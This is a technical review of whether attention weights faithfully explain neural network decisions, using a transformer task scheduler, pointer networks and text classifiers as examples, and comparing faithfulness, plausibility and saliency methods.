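The feature overlapping rate compares a mask with a human judgement about what matters for driving, while attention–action overlap compares attention with what the policy did. Both measures share a weakness, since a mask that keeps the whole image has a perfect feature overlapping rate and inspecting every token gives an attention–action overlap of 1.

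Shi and colleagues' results show why the background elimination rate is needed. They made masks of varying strictness for one agent and measured how well it drove when it saw only the masked images. Across four maps, the feature overlapping rate alone accounted for 27% to 55% of the variation in driving performance, while the product of the two rates accounted for 50% to 76%. In a comparison of training methods, two agents' masks kept nearly all of the relevant area but also a lot of background, and those agents drove worse than a third whose mask hid most of the background.

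### Low overlap as a warning

Overlap is most useful when there is a reason to expect a particular value. If a policy normally attends to the tasks it picks, engineers can use a fall in overlap to find steps to examine. In Fu and colleagues' stress test, the share of steps where the most attended task was not the chosen one rose from 8% to 21%. An engineer could check which tasks received the most attention at those steps, which ones the policy chose instead, and whether it was making mistakes or handling an unfamiliar load sensibly. Engineers can also compute overlap as soon as the scheduler decides, before anyone knows whether the tasks will meet their deadlines.

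Fu and colleagues, however, did not use overlap this way. Their fix for the sparse attention switched on when more than 30% of tasks had almost no slack, a condition anyone can check without looking at attention. To justify monitoring overlap as well, they would need to show that it detects problems that a count of urgent tasks would miss.

Shi and colleagues describe a failure that such a count would not capture. On an unfamiliar map, the car came to a left-hand corner surrounded by grass and a lake. The mask gradually moved off the white edge line and onto the scenery, and the car got stuck. The shift is a plausible clue to what went wrong, but the mask came from an additional network that had not trained on such corners either, so part of the shift could be that network's error.

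## Does sharp attention imply a single chosen token?

Fu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect sharp attention and high overlap to go together. Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. As the temperature of a softmax falls towards zero, the token with the highest score receives all the weight.
2. The policy picks the token with the highest score, using the same scores.
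3. So the most attended token is the one the policy picks.

Softmax divides every score by the temperature, τ, before exponentiating it. Lowering τ widens the differences between the divided scores, so the weights become more uneven. The statement about temperature is a theorem that holds for any softmax with a single highest score. The statement about the policy, the same-scores premise, depends on how the network is built and is false for most networks with attention.

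### How quickly the weight concentrates

Let g be the gap between the highest score and the second highest. After exponentiation, each of the other N − 1 tokens has at most exp(−g/τ) times the value of the top token. The top token's weight, a_max, therefore satisfies

a_max ≥ 1 / (1 + (N − 1) exp(−g/τ)).

As τ falls towards zero, the exponential vanishes and the bound rises to 1, which proves the theorem. At any positive temperature, the guaranteed weight depends on the ratio g/τ and the number of tokens.

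| Ratio g/τ | Guaranteed top weight, 10 tokens | Guaranteed top weight, 600 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The top token gets exactly this weight when all the others tie for second place, and more otherwise. To guarantee the same weight as N grows, the ratio has to grow roughly as ln N. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports this pattern in a task on tables of cards. The temperature that worked best for 8 cards failed at 48 or more, and the one that worked best for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. A temperature that fell as the logarithm of the number of competing pairs grew worked at every size tested, up to 364 cards.

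The scheduler divides its scores by a fixed temperature τ, the square root of the key length. If its four heads split each token's 128-entry vector equally, the key length is 32 and τ is about 5.7, so a g/τ ratio of 5 requires a gap of about 28 between the undivided scores. Training can produce such gaps by enlarging the queries and keys. Even with a fixed temperature, a real computer can reach the limit through rounding. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains that once exp(−g/τ) is too small for the computer's number format, it rounds to zero and the top token gets all the weight. In 16-bit half precision, this happens at a ratio of about 17. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (2024) also lists rounding and temperature scaling among the ways to make softmax act as an exact selection.

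Perfectly sharp attention selects the token with the highest score, which may not be the right one. *Attention at Absolute Zero* describes networks trained to pick the item with the highest priority from sets of up to 16. At zero temperature, they picked the right item in only 36.3% of sets of 4,096 items. Their scores contained small offsets that depended on an item's class. These did no harm in small sets, but in large sets the differences in priority were smaller than the offsets, so the networks ranked items by class instead. Entropy was zero even in the 63.7% of sets where the networks picked the wrong item.

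### Ties

If two tokens tie for the highest score, g is zero and lowering the temperature never separates them. Each ends up with half the weight, and entropy falls only to ln 2, about 0.69.

Fu and colleagues treat exact ties between Q-scores as having probability zero, but their scheduler sorts slack into bins, and two tasks in the same bin have identical tokens unless the designers add remaining work or an identifier. Identical tokens have identical keys, so they get the same attention score at every temperature. If tokens encode only slack and there are 600 tasks and 128 bins, at least five tasks must share a bin. The lowest bin is a likely place for ties during a burst, because it holds every task with less than one bin's width of slack, including tasks that can no longer meet their deadlines. If five tasks tie for the highest score and pruning keeps all five, entropy can't fall below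 ln 5, or 1.61, however sharply attention separates them from the rest.

### Why the same-scores premise carries the argument

Fu and colleagues write that overlap reaches one in the limit "if the action selection is also an argmax of the same scores", where argmax means the item with the highest value. They don't show that their scheduler meets this condition.

If a policy meets this condition, its top-1 overlap is 1 at every temperature, because softmax never changes the order of the scores and the token with the highest score is always the most attended. The overlap is 1 whether the attention weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 or 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. If a policy doesn't meet the condition, lowering the temperature concentrates attention on the top token under one set of scores while the policy still chooses by another, so even in the limit the chosen token need not be the most attended one.

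Sharpness affects overlap if the policy samples tokens with the attention weights as probabilities. With weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, such a policy picks the most attended token 67% of the time. Low entropy would then guarantee high overlap, because the largest weight can't be small when entropy is low. This doesn't apply to the trained scheduler, which always picks the token with the highest Q-score.

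Fu and colleagues add that if the learned scores reliably separate urgent tasks from the rest, runs will show low entropy and high overlap. A wide enough separation does produce low entropy when few tasks are urgent, but it produces high overlap only if the policy also picks the tasks with high attention scores, which is what the argument was meant to show.

### Policies that choose with their attention weights

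The same-scores premise is true by design in pointer networks, which choose their outputs from their own input. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly (2015) trained networks to find the convex hull of a set of points, the smallest convex polygon that encloses them all. With ordinary attention, the network used a blend of the points' vectors to help predict the next corner. The researchers found that the attention weights were already "pointing" at the correct corner, so they removed the blending step and used the weights themselves as the probabilities of choosing each point. With 50 points, the share of polygons that were entirely correct rose from 38.9% to 72.6%.

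A polygon counts as wrong if even one corner is wrong, so the difference per corner was smaller. Vinyals and colleagues also don't report how often the ordinary attention pointed correctly. Still, their observation suggests that attention can fall on the right item while the rest of the network outputs a different one.

*A Structural Model for Contextual Code Changes* (2020) notes that pointer networks and ordinary attention "share almost the same implementation" but differ in principle. A pointer network is trained with a correct answer for each choice. Ordinary attention weights are usually neither correct nor incorrect, because the network only uses them to make a later prediction.

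Many route-planning policies use pointers. The policy in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2018) builds a route one stop at a time. A layer with eight heads first gathers information about the remaining stops into a single vector. A final layer with one head compares this vector with each stop, squeezes the scores into the range from −10 to 10, rules out stops already visited and applies softmax. The resulting weights are the probabilities of going to each stop next. *Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Truck Vehicle Routing Problems* (2022) uses a similar final layer and notes that it needs no value vectors because it computes no weighted sum. The policy in *EGAM* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also ends in a single attention head, but it scores the connections leading out of the current stop instead of the stops themselves.

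When a policy's final-layer attention weights are also its action probabilities, attention entropy equals action entropy, so low attention entropy does mean that the policy strongly prefers one action. But if the policy always takes the most probable stop, top-1 overlap is 1 at every step, even before training, so it provides no evidence about what the policy has learned. Overlap could be lower in Kool and colleagues' eight-head layer because that layer's weights are used to compute a weighted sum and are not action probabilities.

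A pointer's weights also don't explain why the policy prefers one item. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, discuss a similar gap in explanations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". An earlier analysis had in effect explained this by saying that the model attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues write that this "is not a useful explanation", because it doesn't say why the model attended to that word and not another. They measure a head's contribution to a later step by multiplying its attention weight by a second term, which depends on what the head passes on, so the weight alone doesn't determine the contribution.

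### From attention weights to Q-scores

Fu and colleagues' scheduler chooses tasks by their Q-scores, which it computes after the attention scores. The final layer's attention weights blend the value vectors, and the result goes through an output matrix, the residual connection, the feed-forward block and the final projection to produce the Q-scores. The matrices in these later steps don't affect that layer's attention scores, so the architecture doesn't guarantee that the task with the highest attention score also has the highest Q-score. Training could align the two rankings, but the zero-temperature limit can't establish that it does. That would take measurements on the trained network.

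### The idle token's attention weights

If each Q-score comes from its own token's final vector, the token-0 weights that Fu and colleagues measure can affect only the Q-score for idling. Suppose the Q-scores are 5 for a braking task, 3 for a radar task and 1 for idling, and token 0 puts 0.98 of its attention on the braking task. Moving that weight to the radar task might raise the score for idling from 1 to 2, but the scheduler would still run the braking task. Changing the weights would change the action here only if it raised the score for idling above 5. At a step where the scheduler idles, the change would have to lower that score below the best task's score.

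The paper's formula for the Q-scores is ambiguous. As printed, it gives (N + 1)² numbers, but the scheduler needs only N + 1. One fix is to apply a single row of the projection matrix to every token, so that each token gets its own score. Another is to apply the whole matrix to a single vector, such as the one for token 0.

The single-vector repair fits poorly with the rest of the design because the network doesn't use the order of the tasks. If two tasks swapped positions, token 0's final vector would stay the same. Each position would keep its score despite holding a different task, and the scheduler could run the wrong one. Identifiers inside the tokens could prevent this, but the paper treats them as optional. The paper also refers several times to per-token Q-scores and outputs. The per-token design is therefore more likely. Under that design, token 0's final-layer weights don't determine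 which task the scheduler prefers, even with an overlap of 0.92.

Token 0 may attend to the task that the scheduler picks for a different reason. The Q-score for idling estimates the future reward if the processor does nothing now, which depends heavily on whether an urgent task would then miss its deadline. Reading from the most urgent task would help token 0 estimate that reward. The policy also tends to run the most urgent task, so overlap would be high even though token 0's attention did not affect the choice between tasks.

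Each task's row of attention weights feeds into its Q-score. But finding the most urgent task may require a task's token to attend to rival tasks, so the token it attends to most need not be the task the scheduler picks.

### Sharp attention without any effect

Attention can be sharp and match every choice without influencing any of them. Suppose three tasks have slacks of 1, 4 and 6, and a head scores each task by its negative slack. With a temperature of 1, the weights are 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, and the entropy is 0.23. Suppose also that the head's output matrix is all zeros, so the head adds nothing to any token. Each token's slack still reaches the feed-forward block through the residual connection, and the rest of the network computes a Q-score of 10 minus the slack. The Q-scores are 9, 6 and 4, so the policy picks the task with the most attention.

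The three Q-scores don't depend on the weights. But the attention scores and the Q-scores rank the tasks in the same order, so the policy picks the same task as it would if the two sets of scores were identical.

Ordinary training would probably not produce this exact network, because a zero output matrix passes no training signal to the queries and keys. Something else would have to make the attention sharp. An output matrix with very small entries does pass some signal, but the head's effect on the Q-scores could still be too small to change any decision.

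### Uniform attention that decides the action

Attention can also determine an action when it weights every token equally. Suppose there are always three tasks, a head gives each a weight of one third, and each value vector holds a task's remaining work. The weighted sum is the average remaining work, which is one third of the total. The feed-forward block then favours the task with the least slack if the total is 9 or less, and the task with the least work otherwise.

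| Task | Slack | Work under light load | Work under heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 8 | 2 | 10 |

C has a later deadline in the heavy case, which keeps its slack at 8. The total is 7 under light load, so the policy picks B, and 15 under heavy load, so it picks A. The tokens for A and B are the same in both cases, and only the average supplied by the head changes their Q-scores. Without the head's output, A's Q-score would be the same under both loads, and so would B's.

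In both cases, all three tasks receive equal attention, so entropy is at its maximum of 1.10 and no single task has the most attention. Neither measure would detect that attention caused the switch. A real scheduler could plausibly use such an average, since the best choice under overload may depend on the total amount of work waiting.

### Large weights on short vectors

A token's contribution is its attention weight times its vector, so the most attended token may not contribute the most, even when entropy is low. Suppose a head puts 0.96 of its attention on a token whose vector has length 0.1, and 0.04 on one whose vector has length 10. The contributions have lengths 0.096 and 0.4, so the token with little attention contributes about four times as much. The entropy of these weights is 0.17, close to the 0.14 that Fu and colleagues report under normal load.

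Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured these lengths in BERT, a 12-layer language model. They measured each token's value vector after multiplying it by the output matrix, so a head with a zero output matrix would correctly score zero. On average, the lengths within a head had a standard deviation of 22% of their mean. In the head where they varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, about 13-fold. That range could reverse the order of weights of 0.90 and 0.10, which differ 9-fold, but not of 0.96 and 0.04, which differ 24-fold.

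The lengths also varied systematically. BERT uses a separator token to mark the end of a passage, and for this token the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so large weights tended to fall on short vectors, which partly cancelled their effect. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones but did not get noticeably less attention, so the network reduced the contribution of common words in a way that the weights don't show.

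Kobayashi and colleagues then tested whether including the lengths better describes what a translation network does. They matched each English word to the German word that contributed most to it and compared the matches with reference pairs. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% using the weights alone and 25.0% using weight times length. The improvement is modest, given that the weight-based error had a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points across five training runs.

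The choice of which English word to match made a larger difference. The 29.8% error is for the word the network had just received as input. For the word it was about to output, the error using weights was 47.7% even in the best layer. In the early layers, attention tended to fall on the German counterpart of the input word rather than that of the output word.

Multiplying by length corrects the ranking when a large weight falls on a vector close to zero. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because a long vector can point in a direction that later parts of the network don't use.

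### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can also give the same head output. Suppose three tasks have values of 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The rest of the network receives the same number in both cases, so it must act the same way. But the entropy is 0.39 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, and the middle task goes from the most attended to the least.

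Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that different attention weights can give the same output whenever the number of tokens exceeds the length of a head's value vectors by more than one. In a scheduler with 600 tasks and value vectors of length 32, this would hold even if pruning kept five tasks in each of 24 blocks, leaving 120 tasks with nonzero weight. Keeping the head's output and the sum of the weights fixed imposes at most 33 constraints, so there are at least 87 independent ways to shift the weights slightly without changing the output.

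The network may not be able to produce all of these alternatives. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that the proof leaves out the step in which queries and keys generate the weights. Once that step is included, whether other weights are possible depends strongly on the length of the key vectors. The proof still means that an engineer can't infer from a head's output that its most attended token was essential. Researchers have also altered the weights directly to test whether doing so changes a model's predictions.

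### Tokens that already contain other tokens

Brunner and colleagues also measured how much tokens mix across BERT's layers, using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each later vector. The input token at the same position as the vector contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In each of the last two layers, a different token contributed the most at 30% of positions.

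A linear transformation of the final vectors was enough to identify 93% of the original tokens by finding the closest input token in the same sentence. So labeling a final-layer vector with the word at its position has some basis, but a network that attends to the vector could be using information from elsewhere in the sentence.

Fu and colleagues measure attention in the final layer of a two-layer scheduler, so tokens mix only once before that layer. Brunner and colleagues' percentages may not carry over to a network that small, trained on tasks instead of text, but the same ambiguity arises in any network that mixes tokens before the measured layer. If the braking task's token picks up the average workload in the first layer, token 0's attention to it in the second layer may carry information about the workload rather than the brakes.

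## Faithful and plausible explanations

A scheduler's attention can fall on sensible tasks, and on the tasks it picks, without affecting its choices. An explanation based on that attention would convince people but misdescribe the network. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. They argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation describes the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give this judge, because the judge would have little reason to doubt it.

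### One decision, four combinations

Suppose a scheduler has three waiting tasks and runs Brakes.

| Task | Identifier | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 1 | 1 |
| Radar | 2 | 4 |
| Logging | 3 | 9 |

Two different networks could make this choice. One gives the highest Q-score to the task with the least slack, and the other to the task with the lowest identifier, perhaps because urgent tasks happened to have low identifiers during training. Whether an explanation is faithful depends on which network made the decision.

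| Explanation | Network that uses slack | Network that uses identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| "Brakes had the least slack" | Faithful and plausible | Plausible but not faithful |
| "Brakes had the lowest identifier" | Neither | Faithful but not plausible |

An engineer would approve of the slack explanation in both columns because they would judge it by their knowledge of scheduling, not of the network. Changing the input distinguishes the two networks. If Brakes and Radar swap identifiers, the network that uses slack still runs Brakes, while the other switches to Radar.

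Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgement from tests of faithfulness. People who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and wouldn't need one. They also exclude comparisons with answers that people have marked as correct, since an explanation should account for a model's mistakes too.

Even when an explanation helps people with a practical task, that is not evidence that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would trust the model more when the map looked sensible, so they would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

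Jacovi and Goldberg also propose judging how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation simplifies the model, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will usually find one. For example, "It runs the task with the least slack" might describe a scheduler well under normal load and badly during a burst.

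### Why there is no single test

Nobody can hold an explanation up against a network's reasoning and compare them directly. Researchers instead test for things that should be true if the explanation is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind these tests:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
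- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

They don't endorse these assumptions, and a scheduler can easily violate them. If engineers always numbered tasks in order of slack, the two networks above would make identical choices for an entire run while using different information. A policy that switches rules when the total workload passes a threshold, like the earlier one, violates the assumption that the parts of the input contribute independently.

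The tests also give conflicting results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight criteria for evaluating explanations that score or select the inputs behind a single decision. All eight involve changing the input and observing the network's score for its original output.

| Criterion | Change to the input | Sign of a faithful explanation |
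|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Perturb it at random | The importance values predict each change in score |
| Faithfulness correlation | Replace random sets of features | Sets with higher total importance lower the score more |
| Comprehensiveness | Remove the selected features | The score falls a lot |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Disturb features in order of importance | The score falls quickly |
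| Prediction gap, important features | Perturb the top-ranked features | The score changes a lot |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the selected features | The score stays high |
| Insertion | Restore features in order of importance | The score recovers quickly |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | Perturb everything else | The score barely changes |

Shanklin and colleagues construct a case in which a different explanation scores best on each of three of the criteria. A model with four input features gives its output a score of 20. Removing one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign importance values to the features, and each selects the two features with its highest values.

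| Explanation | Importance values | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A predicts the effect of each single removal perfectly, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its two selected features lowers the score by 19, to 1. Explanation B does best on sufficiency because its two features preserve a score of 7. Explanation C selects the two features that matter least on their own, but removing both lowers the score by 19 because each can largely replace the other.

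None of these results is a measurement error. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that people must justify their choice of criterion by the explanation's purpose. An engineer who wants to know whether a wrong slack value for one task would have changed a decision needs an explanation that predicts the effect of a single change. Someone who wants a short summary that is enough to reproduce the decision has more reason to use sufficiency.

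Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that splits the joint effect equally, 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either item on the notice. Splitting the effect makes sense for dividing up responsibility, but it could keep an applicant from finding the error most worth fixing.

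Tests that remove inputs have a particular problem in a scheduler. If the most attended task is also the chosen one, removing it always changes the action, even if attention has no effect, because the scheduler can no longer pick that task. Leaving the task in the queue and changing its slack would be more informative.

Removing words from a sentence often makes it ungrammatical. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured sufficiency for words that people had highlighted as reasons for a label. Across six datasets, the language model BERT was generally more confident with the full text, while the newer ModernBERT was generally more confident with the highlighted words alone. The highlights were the same, so the difference came from the models, possibly from how they handle text without connecting words. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency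 provides only relative information.

*Learning to Explain* (2026) treats problems like these as a reason to prefer plausibility. It describes agreement with human highlights as the more principled standard for high-stakes uses, and trains a network to predict those highlights from attention patterns. Removal tests deserve suspicion, but agreement with human highlights can't replace them, because it doesn't check the explanation against the model. The slack explanation would meet that standard equally well for the scheduler that ignores slack.

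### What the scheduler's statistics are evidence of

Fu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between attention and task criticality. This is evidence of plausibility, because anyone who knows scheduling would expect a good scheduler to attend to critical tasks. The network that uses identifiers could show the same correlation.

Overlap measures behaviour, as does what Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity, which is how well an explanation that can make its own decisions reproduces the model's decisions. An overlap of 0.92 therefore gives the rule "run the most attended task" a fidelity of 92%, close to the 91% of the earlier priority rule. Attention doesn't fully explain the policy's choices, since 8% of them differ from the rule's, and even when the two agree, the overlap doesn't show what produced the choice.

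Entropy mostly reflects readability, which Jacovi and Goldberg treat as separate from both faithfulness and plausibility. A heat map with one bright task is easier to read than one with hundreds of faint ones, but it isn't necessarily more convincing. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025) found this in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, when they trained text classifiers with a penalty on attention entropy. Mild penalties made attention more like human highlights, but a stronger one narrowed it too far. For one pair of sentences about two children on a rug, attention was left on just "with" in one sentence and "rug" in the other. On that dataset, the classifier's F-score, a measure of accuracy, also fell from 0.815 to about 0.793.

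Fu and colleagues list interpretability among their scheduler's gains over classical schedulers. This is hard to accept if interpretability is judged by faithfulness, because the earliest-deadline rule is already a complete and faithful explanation of a scheduler that follows it.

### Training attention to look right

Attention is often implausible without special training. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot, 2025) examines a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. People explaining these judgements mostly highlighted nouns, verbs and adjectives, while the network's attention fell largely on punctuation and words such as "the". A simple rule that highlighted words with similar meanings in the two sentences matched the human choices better than attention did.

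Researchers can train attention to match those choices directly. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, used a dataset of 20,148 English posts in which annotators had highlighted the words that justified labelling a post as offensive or hateful. They trained BERT to classify the posts and also trained the weights of one of its 144 attention heads to be close to the human highlights. They took these weights from the row of the token BERT uses for classification. In the table, the match with highlights runs from 0 to 1, and a highlighted passage counts as found if the model's version and the annotators' version overlap by more than half.

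| Measure | Ordinary BERT attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Match with human highlights (higher is more plausible) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is more faithful) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is more faithful) | 0.057 | −0.013 |
| Classification F1 (higher is more accurate) | 0.674 | 0.682 |

Plausibility quadrupled, while faithfulness became slightly worse by one criterion and slightly better by the other. The figures for ordinary BERT come from an earlier paper, so small differences could reflect how the two teams trained or scored their models. Eilertsen and colleagues also varied the strength of the second goal in their own setup. The match with highlights rose from 0.019 without that goal to 0.572 at its highest strength, while classification F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. They don't report faithfulness for this comparison, although that would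 have been the cleanest test of whether it changes with plausibility.

The gap was wider on 7,000 Portuguese posts. The trained attention matched human highlights better than SHAP, a method that estimates each word's contribution by varying which words the model receives (0.716 against 0.660 with the same type of model). But it was much less faithful than SHAP as measured by comprehensiveness (0.454 against 0.846). It was again more faithful as measured by sufficiency, though only slightly (−0.036 against 0.022).

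Eilertsen and colleagues also got similar results from every head they tried training in the later layers. If those heads had different functions before training, this suggests that researchers can impose a convincing pattern on almost any head without changing the model's decisions much.

Engineers could do the same to a scheduler by rewarding a head for attending to urgent tasks. The correlation between the head's attention and urgency would rise, and so would overlap, because the policy already picks mostly urgent tasks. Neither increase would mean the policy had started to rely on that head.

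### Whether heat maps help people

An explanation might be useful even if its faithfulness is uncertain. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats utility as a third quality alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation has utility if it helps people achieve a goal.

In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran an experiment with 180 people who had no background in machine learning. They randomly assigned the participants to nine groups of about 20 and showed them an image classifier's predictions for photographs of birds. Five groups also saw heat maps, with a different method used for each group. Three saw other kinds of explanation, such as how an image would have to change to get a different prediction. The last group saw no explanations.

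Participants then predicted which images the classifier would get right. The heat-map groups did not do significantly better than the group without explanations. Explanations based on concepts such as "stripes", and those based on changes to the image, led to significantly better predictions. People also found them more useful, with average ratings of 7.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the heat maps. In a further test, the heat maps didn't help people judge which of three classifiers was most reliable.

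Despite its title, the study tested heat maps rather than attention weights. The maps estimate how much each part of an image affected the output of the classifier, an older type of image network without softmax attention. Akula and Zhu chose to work with images partly because earlier studies had found such maps to be reasonably faithful for them. If these maps were faithful, the result suggests that a faithful map may still not help people anticipate a model's mistakes. With about 20 people per group, though, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

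### The case for saliency methods

Methods like those are called saliency methods, and unlike attention weights, they are designed to estimate how much each input matters to an output. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) see no good reason for a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered most to use attention instead. Saliency methods usually cover the whole path from input to output, while attention weights describe one point along it, where the tokens may already contain information from each other. Researchers even evaluate attention by comparing it with saliency scores, which raises the question of why they don't just use the scores.

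Three main approaches relate a model's output to its inputs. Occlusion removes or blanks out an input and measures the change in the output. Propagation methods work backwards layer by layer to divide the output score among the inputs. Gradient methods measure sensitivity by calculating how the output would respond to a small change in each input. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value then estimates how much that input contributed.

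The earlier scheduler, whose attention was sharp but had no effect on its scores, shows the advantage of gradients over attention weights. Each Q-score was 10 minus the task's own slack, so its gradient is −1 for that slack and 0 for the slack of every other task. The gradients correctly show that the tasks don't influence each other's scores, which can't be determined from the attention weights.

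The same example shows a weakness of multiplying each gradient by the slack. The contributions are −1, −4 and −6, so the task the policy picks has the smallest contribution in magnitude. A related method, integrated gradients, measures contributions relative to a chosen reference input. With a slack of 10 as the reference, the contributions are 9, 6 and 4, and the picked task has the largest. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the first measures the difference from zero slack and the second measures the difference from a slack of 10. Integrated gradients would be harder to apply to TempoNet, because its slack vectors are learned and there is no obvious reference vector that means "no urgency".

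Bastings and Filippova acknowledge other faults in saliency methods. Occlusion can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change only because the input is unusual. Some saliency methods have proved unreliable. Even a good one gives only a list of scores, which can't fully express a rule such as "switch to the shortest task when the total workload is high".

Saving computation is a weaker argument for attention. Bastings and Filippova anticipated this argument in 2020 and answered that many saliency methods are still very efficient, because they need at most one backward pass in addition to the usual forward pass. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues later still counted the extra computation for every decision as a drawback. A scheduler that must decide in under a millisecond might not have time to calculate saliency, but engineers could save the queues and calculate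 it afterwards.

Bastings and Filippova still consider it reasonable to study what attention heads do inside a model, and they point to an experiment in which attention trained on human highlights helped people finish a task faster. When a head affects the output, its weights are also part of an explanation, because they show how much of each token's value vector the head passed on.

Attention can also suggest hypotheses to test by other means. Suppose that during bursts a scheduler keeps attending to a long task that it never runs. An engineer might guess that the network is estimating whether there will be time for that task later. Changing only the task's remaining work would show whether that quantity affects which task runs now.

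## Do attention weights explain predictions? The dispute over text classifiers

Two papers began a long dispute over whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the weights inside text classifiers and found that the predictions often stayed the same. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these experiments did not justify the first paper's title. The dispute is mainly about faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the network actually reached its prediction. Both papers study recurrent networks, which were common for text before transformers replaced them.

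### A classifier with one attention layer

The main network in both papers is a BiLSTM, which processes a text word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and updates a vector at each word. The resulting vector for each word can contain information from any part of the text. A single attention layer gives each vector a weight, and the final layer computes the prediction from the weighted sum. No residual connection bypasses the attention layer, so everything that reaches the prediction passes through the weights. That should make attention a better explanation here than in a transformer, where much of the output can bypass a given layer's weights.

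Jain and Wallace trained such networks to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, two properties should hold:

- The weights should correlate with other measures of each word's importance.
- Different weights should produce different predictions. Otherwise the different weights would explain the same prediction equally well.

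### Comparison with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace also measured importance by the gradient, which they calculated while holding the attention weights fixed, and by leave-one-out, a form of occlusion that removes one word at a time.

They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of word pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no relationship. At 0.4, the rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs.

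They also tested a simpler "averaging" network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, so each word's vector contains no information about the other words. The table gives the average tau between attention and gradients. Where it gives a range, the two ends are the averages for the two classes.

| Dataset | Decision | Average length in tokens | BiLSTM | Averaging network |
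|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Positive or negative sentence | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDb | Positive or negative film review | 179 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | World or business news | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Baseball or hockey | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes | Whether a hospital summary has a diabetes code | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Anemia | Acute or chronic anemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
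| CNN | Missing name in a question about an article | 761 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Leave-one-out gave similar results for the BiLSTM, with a tau of about 0.33 on SST and between 0.05 and 0.14 on 20 Newsgroups.

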